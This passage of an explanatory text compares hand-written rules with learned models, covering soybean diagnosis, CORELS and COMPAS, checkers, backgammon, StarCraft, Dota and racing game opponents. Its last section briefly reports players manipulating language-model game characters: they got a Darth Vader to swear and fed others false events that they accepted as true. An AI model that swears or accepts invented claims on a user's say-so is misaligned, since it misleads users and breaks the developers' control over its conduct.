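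The learning program copied diagnoses that pathologists had made, so its success depended on their skill and does not show that a machine could diagnose soybeans better than they could. The results compare what the experts did with what they said they did, and support Feigenbaum's view that experts know more than they realize. The results also fit Dreyfus's suspicion of the rules that experts give in interviews, though he would not have expected a different set of explicit rules to do so well.

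Some of the gap may have come from translating the pathologists' descriptions into rules. The researchers assumed the 80% and 20% weights, and they chose the scoring formula and the minimum score for each set of rules by experiment. If they ran those experiments on the 340 test cases, both results would be somewhat too high.

Marion Edwards, at the University of Buckingham, tried to check the experiment with the public data in 1990. According to her notes in Bloedorn (1992), *Soybean data explanation*, she could not reproduce the published results for the pathologists' rules, even for simple ones. The data contained contradictions, such as 144 plants that had normal stems but had fallen over, probably because someone had swapped the codes for "yes" and "no". One of the pathologists' rules required below-normal rainfall for a root disease, but all ten cases of the disease in her data had above-normal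 rainfall. When she asked Michalski about the problems, his group sent her another file. It was not the original data either, but it helped her decide how to correct the contradictions, and the corrections made little difference to her results. Because neither file was the one used to calculate the published accuracies, her work neither confirms nor refutes them.

Learned rules were not always so clearly better. In *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models versus "Hand Crafted" Expert Systems*, Ben-David and Frank compared an Israeli financial institution's credit-rating expert system with 36 learned models, all on standard settings, using 390 of the institution's loan decisions. The expert system gave the correct rating, out of ten, in 43.3% of cases. The best learned model, naive Bayes, did so in 48.7%, but none of the 36 was better than the expert system by a statistically significant margin.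 When the task was instead to predict a number as close as possible to the correct rating, seven learned models were significantly better.

With only 390 cases, the study could easily have missed a real advantage of five percentage points. It is still useful alongside the soybean experiment because it compared a commercial system, carefully built by hand, with more than one learning method. Ben-David and Frank concluded that someone without much knowledge of machine learning would struggle to beat such a system.

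### Learning a ladder

ID3 usually finds a small tree, but it comes with no guarantee. Rivest proved one for decision lists, the formal version of the if-else ladder, provided that each rung tests at most k facts. The method is simple:

1. Look for a test of at most k facts that picks out only cases with the same answer.
2. Make that test and its answer the next rung.
3. Remove the cases it picked out.
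4. Repeat until no cases remain. If no suitable test exists at some point, report that no such list fits the data.

If each rung can test up to two facts (k = 2), the program might start on the weather table with "overcast", which picks out four suitable mornings. "Sunny with high humidity" then removes three unsuitable ones, and "raining and windy" removes two more. The remaining five are all suitable, so the last rung is "else, yes". With k = 1, the program can't find another rung to add after "overcast" and "hot", which proves that no ladder with one fact per rung fits the table.

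The program never has to change an earlier rule. If some list fits all the cases, it also fits the cases left after any are removed, so an early choice cannot make the task impossible.

A list that fits past cases may still fail on new ones. The risk depends on how many different lists are possible, because with enough of them one will fit by luck. If there are N possible lists, then

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln N + ln(1/δ))

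random cases are enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, any list that fits all m of them will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases. This assumes that the new cases come from the same source and that some list of this kind is actually correct.

Twenty yes-or-no facts allow 1,048,576 situations. With one fact per rung, about 3,300 cases are enough to be 99% sure of an error rate of 5% or less. With two facts per rung, the formula gives about 109,000. Fewer cases will often do, but these figures show why short conditions matter. For any fixed number k of facts per rung, the number of cases and the computing time grow only as a power of the total number of facts, while the number of situations doubles with each new fact.

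The method may not find the *shortest* list. The "overcast" rung above is unnecessary, since overcast mornings would reach "else, yes" anyway. Rivest noted that finding the shortest list is NP-hard, so probably no method can find it quickly in every case.

### CORELS and COMPAS

Thirty years later, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, showed that a program can often find the best short list anyway. Their algorithm, CORELS, scores each list by adding the fraction of cases it gets wrong to a small penalty for each rule, and the best list is the one with the lowest score. With a penalty of 0.005, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than 0.5% of the cases.

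CORELS can rule out most lists without examining them. Suppose the first two rules of a list misclassify 35% of all cases. Those cases never reach the later rules, so the later rules can't correct the errors. If the program has already found a complete list with a score of 0.34, it can discard every list that starts with those two rules. When the same tests in a different order pick out the same cases, it keeps only the most accurate order. Once it has examined or discarded every possible list, it has proved that the best one it found is optimal. On data with thousands of cases, it generally found the best list within seconds and finished the proof within about ten minutes.

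The main example uses records from Broward County, Florida, to predict whether someone will commit another crime within two years. CORELS produced this ladder:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Else, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict yes.
3. Else, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict yes.
4. Else, predict no.

American courts have used a commercial program called COMPAS for such predictions. It scores people from 1 to 10 based on more than 130 questions, and its method is secret. Angelino and colleagues counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of "yes". They divided the records into ten parts and tested on each part a list learned from the other nine. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS 66.0%. Accuracy varied much more from one part to another than between the two methods.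 Several other learning methods, some far more complicated, did no better.

The extra questions did not make COMPAS more accurate here, though the comparison slightly favored CORELS. CORELS learned from Broward County's own records, while COMPAS was a general product, and reducing its ten scores to "yes" or "no" discards some information. Both methods were wrong about a third of the time. The proof of optimality does not rule out such errors, because it covers only the cases used for learning and the conditions the program was allowed to consider.

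### The argument for rules that people can read

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, it wrongly predicted that they would more often for black people than for white people. The CORELS lists show the same pattern, although their rules do not use race. Angelino and colleagues suggest that this is because black people in the data were younger on average and had longer criminal records, with 4.4 crimes compared with 2.6. This explains the pattern but does not show that it is fair, since people can disagree about whether a court should hold someone's age against them.

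The ladder at least lets everyone see what they are disagreeing about. A 19-year-old man with no record can point to the first rung and object that a woman of the same age would get the opposite prediction. He could not do this with COMPAS, and he would also have trouble finding out whether a clerk had entered one of the 130 answers wrongly. In serious criminal trials, courts had miscalculated even a simple score with only nine factors and a published formula.

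Cynthia Rudin, one of the creators of CORELS, argued more generally in 2019 that nobody should use a secret or incomprehensible model for a high-stakes decision if a readable one is equally accurate. She said readable models often are when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age and prior offenses. Rudin also rejected the common compromise of adding a second program to explain the first, because an explanation that always matched the original model could replace it, and any other explanation would sometimes be wrong.

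Evidence that short rules can be accurate long predates CORELS. Holte (1993) cites a comparison on five datasets in which rules with one or two attributes beat more complex rules on four. In Ben-David and Frank's credit study, a model using a single attribute was 47.7% accurate, within one percentage point of the best model.

A readable rule may still be a poor basis for policy. Angelino and colleagues warn that their lists only predict. The lists do not account for the different harms of jailing a harmless person and releasing a dangerous one, or show what would make anyone less likely to reoffend.

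### When nobody can name the conditions

ID3, Rivest's method and CORELS all choose among attributes that people have supplied. Bloomfield, a critic of rule learning in the 1980s, illustrated this limitation by giving a program called Expert-Ease the x and y coordinates of various points and asking it to recognize those on the line where x equals y. It produced a clumsy rule made of numerical cutoffs. Someone who thought of adding the attribute "x equals y" would have got a perfect rule with one test.

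Bratko and Michie, in *Some comments on rule induction*, replied that rules written by hand have the same limitation, and that learning programs help experts notice when an attribute is missing or useless. Michie was a director of the company that supplied Expert-Ease, but both points are fair. Bloomfield answered that deciding whether an attribute matters takes the slow reflection that rule learning was supposed to avoid.

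This was manageable for soybeans because pathologists could name the 35 or so things worth looking at, but nobody can do that for a photograph. The raw facts are the brightnesses of the pixels, and no single pixel reveals much about whether the picture contains a cat. Even an image of 28 by 28 pixels, each black or white, has about 10²³⁶ possible versions. Moving the cat slightly to the left changes many pixels, so a ladder that tested particular ones would fail. A useful ladder would need conditions such as "there is a pointed ear", and writing a test for a pointed ear is nearly as hard as the original problem. Speech and language are similar, because the sound of a word varies with the speaker and the words around it, and its meaning varies with the context.

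Neural networks succeeded at these tasks because they learn the attributes as well as how to use them. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes on a value that depends on the total. During training, an algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to all the weights to reduce the network's errors. In a network for images, units in the early layters typically come to respond to edges, and units in later layers to textures and parts of objects, though no one has described these features to the network.

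In a 2012 contest, programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as right if the correct category was among the program's five best guesses. A neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on image features that people had designed. The network had about 60 million weights, and no one could learn from reading them why it had mistaken one animal for another.

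This success is good evidence that short rules are not enough for everything, but Rudin's argument was mainly about tables of meaningful facts, where neural networks have often had no such advantage. Cases that combine high stakes with images, such as medical scans, are harder. Rudin and her colleagues have built networks that display similar parts of training images as the reasons for a classification. These reasons are easier to check than millions of weights but much less explicit than a ladder of if-then rules.

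### Drafting rules with language models

Large language models, which are neural networks trained on text, can also write if-then rules. A model given a handbook of plant diseases could draft diagnostic rules without any interviews with experts. The soybean experiment is a reason to be careful with such a draft, because a handbook contains only what experts have managed to put into words.

A language model might be more useful for suggesting attributes, such as "x equals y" for the points on the graph. An algorithm like CORELS could then test the suggestions against past cases and keep only those that improved its predictions. Either way, somebody needs cases with known answers to check the rules, because a rule that tests for low rainfall instead of high will still run without an error, as will a behavior tree with its branches in the wrong order.

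## Game opponents that learn

Learning from records requires cases with known answers. In a game, nobody may know the best move, but a program can check whether it won. In reinforcement learning, the program uses such results to learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Some programs only adjust how much weight to give facts that a programmer chose, while others learn the whole process of choosing actions from what they observe.

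### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described a program that searched a few moves ahead, as chess programs do, and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each f is a feature of the board, such as how freely the pieces can move, and each w is the weight of a feature. Arthur Samuel listed 38 features, and the program chose 16 of them and learned their weights. He handled piece advantage, the most important feature, separately and kept its weight fixed.

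The program could correct its weights without a teacher because looking ahead gives a better estimate than judging a position directly. Suppose it scores a position at 4, and on its next turn a search gives 10. The first score was probably too low, so the features that raised it should get more weight and those that lowered it should get less. After each move, the program also marked its least useful feature. A feature with eight marks went to the back of a reserve list, and the program tried another.

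After 28 games, most of them against a copy of itself, the program had improved from extremely poor play to "better-than-average". Its learning was erratic, though, and it still couldn't win with two kings against one in a double corner.

Samuel fixed the value of pieces because it defined the program's goal. If the sign had been reversed, the program would have become better and better at giving its pieces away. He also had no satisfactory way to make the program invent features, and he could not define some of the concepts that expert players seemed to use. Programs that learn if-then rules from a list of attributes are similarly limited to the attributes on the list.

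### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, evaluated positions with a neural network that could form its own features. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, explains that backgammon is hard to search because each turn has 21 possible dice rolls with about 20 legal moves each, or several hundred continuations. The program therefore had to rely mainly on judging positions well. It estimated the likely result after each legal move and picked the move with the best estimate.

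It learned by making each estimate agree better with the next one:

change in weights = α(Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × (∇Yₜ + λ∇Yₜ₋₁ + λ²∇Yₜ₋₂ + …)

Yₜ is the estimate for position t, and α is a small number that limits the size of each change. ∇Yₜ lists how much a small increase in each weight would raise that estimate. Suppose the program estimates White's chance of winning at 0.50, and one move later at 0.58. The difference of 0.08 is positive, so the program changes the weights to raise its earlier estimates. If λ is 0.7, the latest of these gets the full correction, the one before it gets 0.7 of it, and the one before that gets 0.49. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate.

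The network began with random weights and played both sides. Some early games lasted thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play. After 200,000 games, a network given only the positions of the pieces played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games using hand-designed features. When Tesauro added those features to the new network, it became much stronger than any previous program.

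In late 1991, the first version lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players, or about a quarter of a point per game. A later version lost by one point over 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion. Luck with the dice affects the result of 40 games too much to establish that the two were equal, but Robertie also estimated that the program was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best players.

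### Learning which hand-written rules to use

Dynamic scripting adds learning to the older technique of if-then rules. People write the rules, and the program learns how often to use each one. In *Adaptive game AI with dynamic scripting*, Spronck, Ponsen and colleagues (2006) tested it in a simulated role-playing game in which teams of two fighters and two wizards fought each other. Each fighter had 20 possible rules, such as "if my health is below 50%, try to heal myself", and each wizard had 50.

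Here is one update for a fighter, with a made-up result:

1. Every rule starts with a weight of 100, for a total of 2,000. The program draws five rules at random, and each has a 100/2,000, or 5%, chance on the first draw. It arranges them by priorities that the designers set and adds default rules at the end. During the fight, the fighter uses this script as an if-else ladder.
2. Suppose the fighter's team wins, and four of the five rules fired during the fight. The program gives the fighter a fitness score, F, between 0 and 1. The team's result and the fighter's own survival count for 30% each, and the team's health and the damage to the enemy for 20% each. Suppose F is 0.72.
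3. The break-even score is 0.3. Above it, each rule that fired gains 100 × (F − 0.3)/0.7, which is 60 here. The four weights rise to 160.
4. The total must stay at 2,000, so the other 16 weights fall by 15 each, to 85.

Each of the four rules now has an 8% chance of being picked on the first draw, and each of the others has a 4.25% chance. Suppose the fighter uses the same four rules again and loses, with a fitness of 0.18. The penalty is 70 × (0.3 − 0.18)/0.3, or 28, so the weight of each of the four rules falls to 132 and the weight of each other rule rises to 92.

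All four rules get the same reward, even if one of them did nothing useful. That matters less over many fights, because a useless rule will also appear in losing scripts.

Spronck and colleagues tested the learning team against seven tactics that followed fixed scripts. They measured how many fights the team needed before it was consistently ahead, based on the average fitness over ten fights, so the lowest possible result was 10.

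| Opposing tactic | Dynamic scripting | Dynamic scripting with better starting weights | Monte Carlo control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 53 | 17 | 97 |
| Disabling | 13 | 10 | 13 |
| Cursing | 44 | 13 | 114 |
| Defensive | 24 | 10 | 55 |
| Random for the whole team | 51 | 12 | 122 |
| Random for each character | 41 | 13 | 84 |
| Changes after each loss | 52 | 12 | 189 |

Monte Carlo control is a more conventional kind of reinforcement learning than dynamic scripting. It averages the results of each action in each situation, so old results make it slow to adapt when the enemy changes tactics. Dynamic scripting coped better with an enemy that changed tactics after losing, as many human players do.

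Some runs took much longer than average. One run against the random team tactic took 480 fights, far more than most players would sit through. Starting with higher weights for rules that had done well in earlier tests reduced the worst case to 71 fights, which makes the method much more practical. The program could still use only rules that someone had written.

The method also worked in *Neverwinter Nights*, a commercial role-playing game from 2002. The learning team needed an average of 21 fights to get ahead of the game's own scripts, or 35 after the developers improved them.

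Spronck and colleagues then changed the aim from winning to an even contest. They set a ceiling on the weights and stopped the program from using any rule whose weight exceeded it. The ceiling fell by 10% after each win and rose by 10% after each loss, so a team that won too often could no longer use its best rules. In *Neverwinter Nights*, this reduced the team's wins from 79.4 to 49.8 out of 100. All the opponents in these tests were scripts, so the results do not show whether people would enjoy playing against such a team.

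### From the screen to the controls

A policy specifies what to do in each situation, or the probability of each action. The guard's if-else ladder is a hand-written policy. In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind described a program that learned policies for 49 Atari video games from the screen pixels and the score. A neural network estimated the future reward from each action, and the program usually chose the action with the highest estimate. It used the same method for every game but trained a separate network for each.

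The program scored at least three-quarters as much as a professional games tester on 29 of the games. It made almost no progress in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to complete a long series of moves before earning any points, because nearly every attempt earned nothing and so gave the program very little to learn from.

### AlphaStar and StarCraft's scripted opponent

The strategy game *StarCraft II* allows a direct comparison between scripted and learned opponents. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) describe its built-in opponent as a set of handcrafted rules with ten levels of difficulty. At the top three levels, it cheats by getting extra resources or seeing more of the map. It uses a narrow range of strategies, which people can learn to exploit. Even so, the learning programs that Vinyals and colleagues tried in 2017 could not beat the easiest level in the full game.

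In 2018, *TStarBots* presented two programs that could beat even the built-in opponent's cheating levels. One used reinforcement learning and the other used hand-written rules, so following rules does not by itself explain why the built-in opponent lost.

DeepMind first trained the neural network in its program AlphaStar on recorded games, to predict a human player's next action. With this training alone, according to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the program won 95% of games against "Elite", the strongest built-in level that does not cheat.

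The network then improved by reinforcement learning in a league of AlphaStar versions that played one another. A program that plays only its latest version can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, because it forgets how to beat old ones as it learns to beat new ones. The league therefore kept earlier versions as opponents. It ran for 14 days, and each version played up to 200 years' worth of games. AlphaStar beat the professional Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 and, after another week of training, beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the world's strongest players, by the same score.

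Those matches used one map and one of the game's three races. AlphaStar could also see all the visible parts of the map at once, while people have to move a camera. MaNa later beat a prototype that had to use the camera, but the prototype had trained for only seven days.

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) tested a version of their StarCraft II program that used the game's camera, had limits on how fast it could act, and played all three races. It played anonymously on the game's public servers after each stage of training.

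| Stage | Training | Standing among ranked players |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 971,000 recorded games, then 16,000 wins by the strongest players | above 84% |
| Middle | 27 days in the league | top 0.5% |
| Final | 44 days in the league | above 99.8% |

After the imitation stage, AlphaStar won 96% of its games against the scripted Elite opponent in one of the match-ups, so that opponent was already nearly useless as a test. Long training in the league then took AlphaStar from good amateur play to the game's highest rank. The program depended heavily on human examples. In a smaller experiment, a version that learned without them reached a rating of only 149, compared with 603 for the Elite opponent and 1,540 for the version that used them.

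Few people could study AlphaStar's habits during the online test, because they didn't know who their opponent was. AlphaStar's high rating therefore does not show how well it would play against someone who faced it repeatedly.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI tested for that kind of weakness in *Dota 2*, a game between two teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the program, OpenAI Five, trained for ten months, mostly against its latest version. It beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. OpenAI then let the public play it for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Those wins included 3,140 games that people abandoned, but without them it still won 99%. Twenty-nine teams beat it, for a total of 42 losses.

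OpenAI Five learned to play *Dota 2*, but hand-written scripts decided the order in which its characters bought items and controlled the courier that delivered them. People also chose its rewards, which it received for collecting resources as well as for winning. The program mastered a reduced version of the game, with only 17 of the 117 characters.

Learning did not remove the need for upkeep either. About every two weeks, OpenAI's staff had to adapt the network to a change in the game or their own program, then continue training. They switched to a new version of *Dota 2* only eight days before the match with the champions.

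### Why most games still use scripts

Behavior trees and other hand-written methods remain common in commercial games mainly because they give designers control. A designer who wants the guard to flee sooner can raise the guard's health threshold from 20 to 30. To get the same change from a neural network, the team would have to alter the rewards or training examples, retrain it, and check that nothing else had got worse.

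Scripts are also easier to test, because testers can recreate a situation and see the same rule fire. An opponent that learns during play becomes a slightly different program for each player. Spronck and colleagues reported that publishers were reluctant to release such games for fear that the characters would learn to play badly, and suggested using dynamic scripting during testing instead, to find weaknesses in hand-written scripts. A developer can also train a network in advance and stop its learning before release. This avoids the publishers' main fear, but the developer still has to retrain the network when the game changes.

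The computing power an opponent needs also matters. *StarCraft II*'s scripted opponent needs little, while each AlphaStar player ran on a high-end graphics processor. A player's computer also needs its graphics processor to draw the game, and a match with seven such opponents would take a lot of computing power.

The need for a beatable opponent is a weaker reason to avoid learning. Developers could use dynamic scripting to aim for an even contest, or use a less trained version of a strong program for an easier level. Making the opponent's mistakes look natural is harder.

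### Gran Turismo Sophy

The racing game *Gran Turismo 7* shows that a commercial game can overcome these difficulties. Sony's AI researchers developed its learned driver, Gran Turismo Sophy. Peter Wurman and colleagues reported in 2022 that Sophy became faster than 95% of the human drivers in their comparison within a day or two of training, then needed at least nine more days to cut its lap times by tenths of a second. Four Sophy cars lost a team contest to four of the best human players in July 2021, by 86 points to 70. After the researchers changed the network and its training, Sophy won the rematch in October by 104 to 52.

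Sophy became a permanent part of Gran Turismo 7 in November 2023, as an opponent for quick races. A paid expansion on 4 December 2025 added 50 races that use Sophy 3.0 exclusively, according to Gran Turismo's announcement. In October 2026, *Gran Turismo 7's unprecedented Spec IV update* (Harrison-Lord, 2026) attributed the game's latest large update to unexpected growth in the number of players.

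So a learned opponent can be reliable and cheap enough to sell, but racing is a favorable case. A program can measure its progress around the track many times a second, and people readily accept a fast driver as a good one. Even there, the researchers had difficulty with etiquette, because they had to penalize collisions without making Sophy so cautious that people could push it aside. It would be much harder to define rewards for a guard who has to be frightening, fair and occasionally foolish.

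### Characters that use language models

By the end of 2025, several games had characters that used a large language model, but mostly for conversation or planning. In May 2025, *Fortnite* added a Darth Vader who could join the player's team and answer spoken questions using words generated by Google's Gemini model. Players soon got him to swear, and the developer, Epic Games, corrected the character the same day. In *Where Winds Meet*, released outside China in November, some characters chat through a language model. Players reported getting what they wanted by typing descriptions of events that had not happened, which the characters accepted as true.

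The life simulation *inZOI* used a small language model to plan characters' days according to their personalities and recent experiences. The model ran on the player's graphics card rather than in a data center, so players needed a suitable card.

These characters are only partial counterexamples, because a companion or a neighbor does not have to provide a fair fight. But they show that some developers will give up control over exact words in return for conversations that nobody could fully script. The Vader incident shows why a developer might hesitate, because a writer can check every line in a script before release but not every reply a language model might give.
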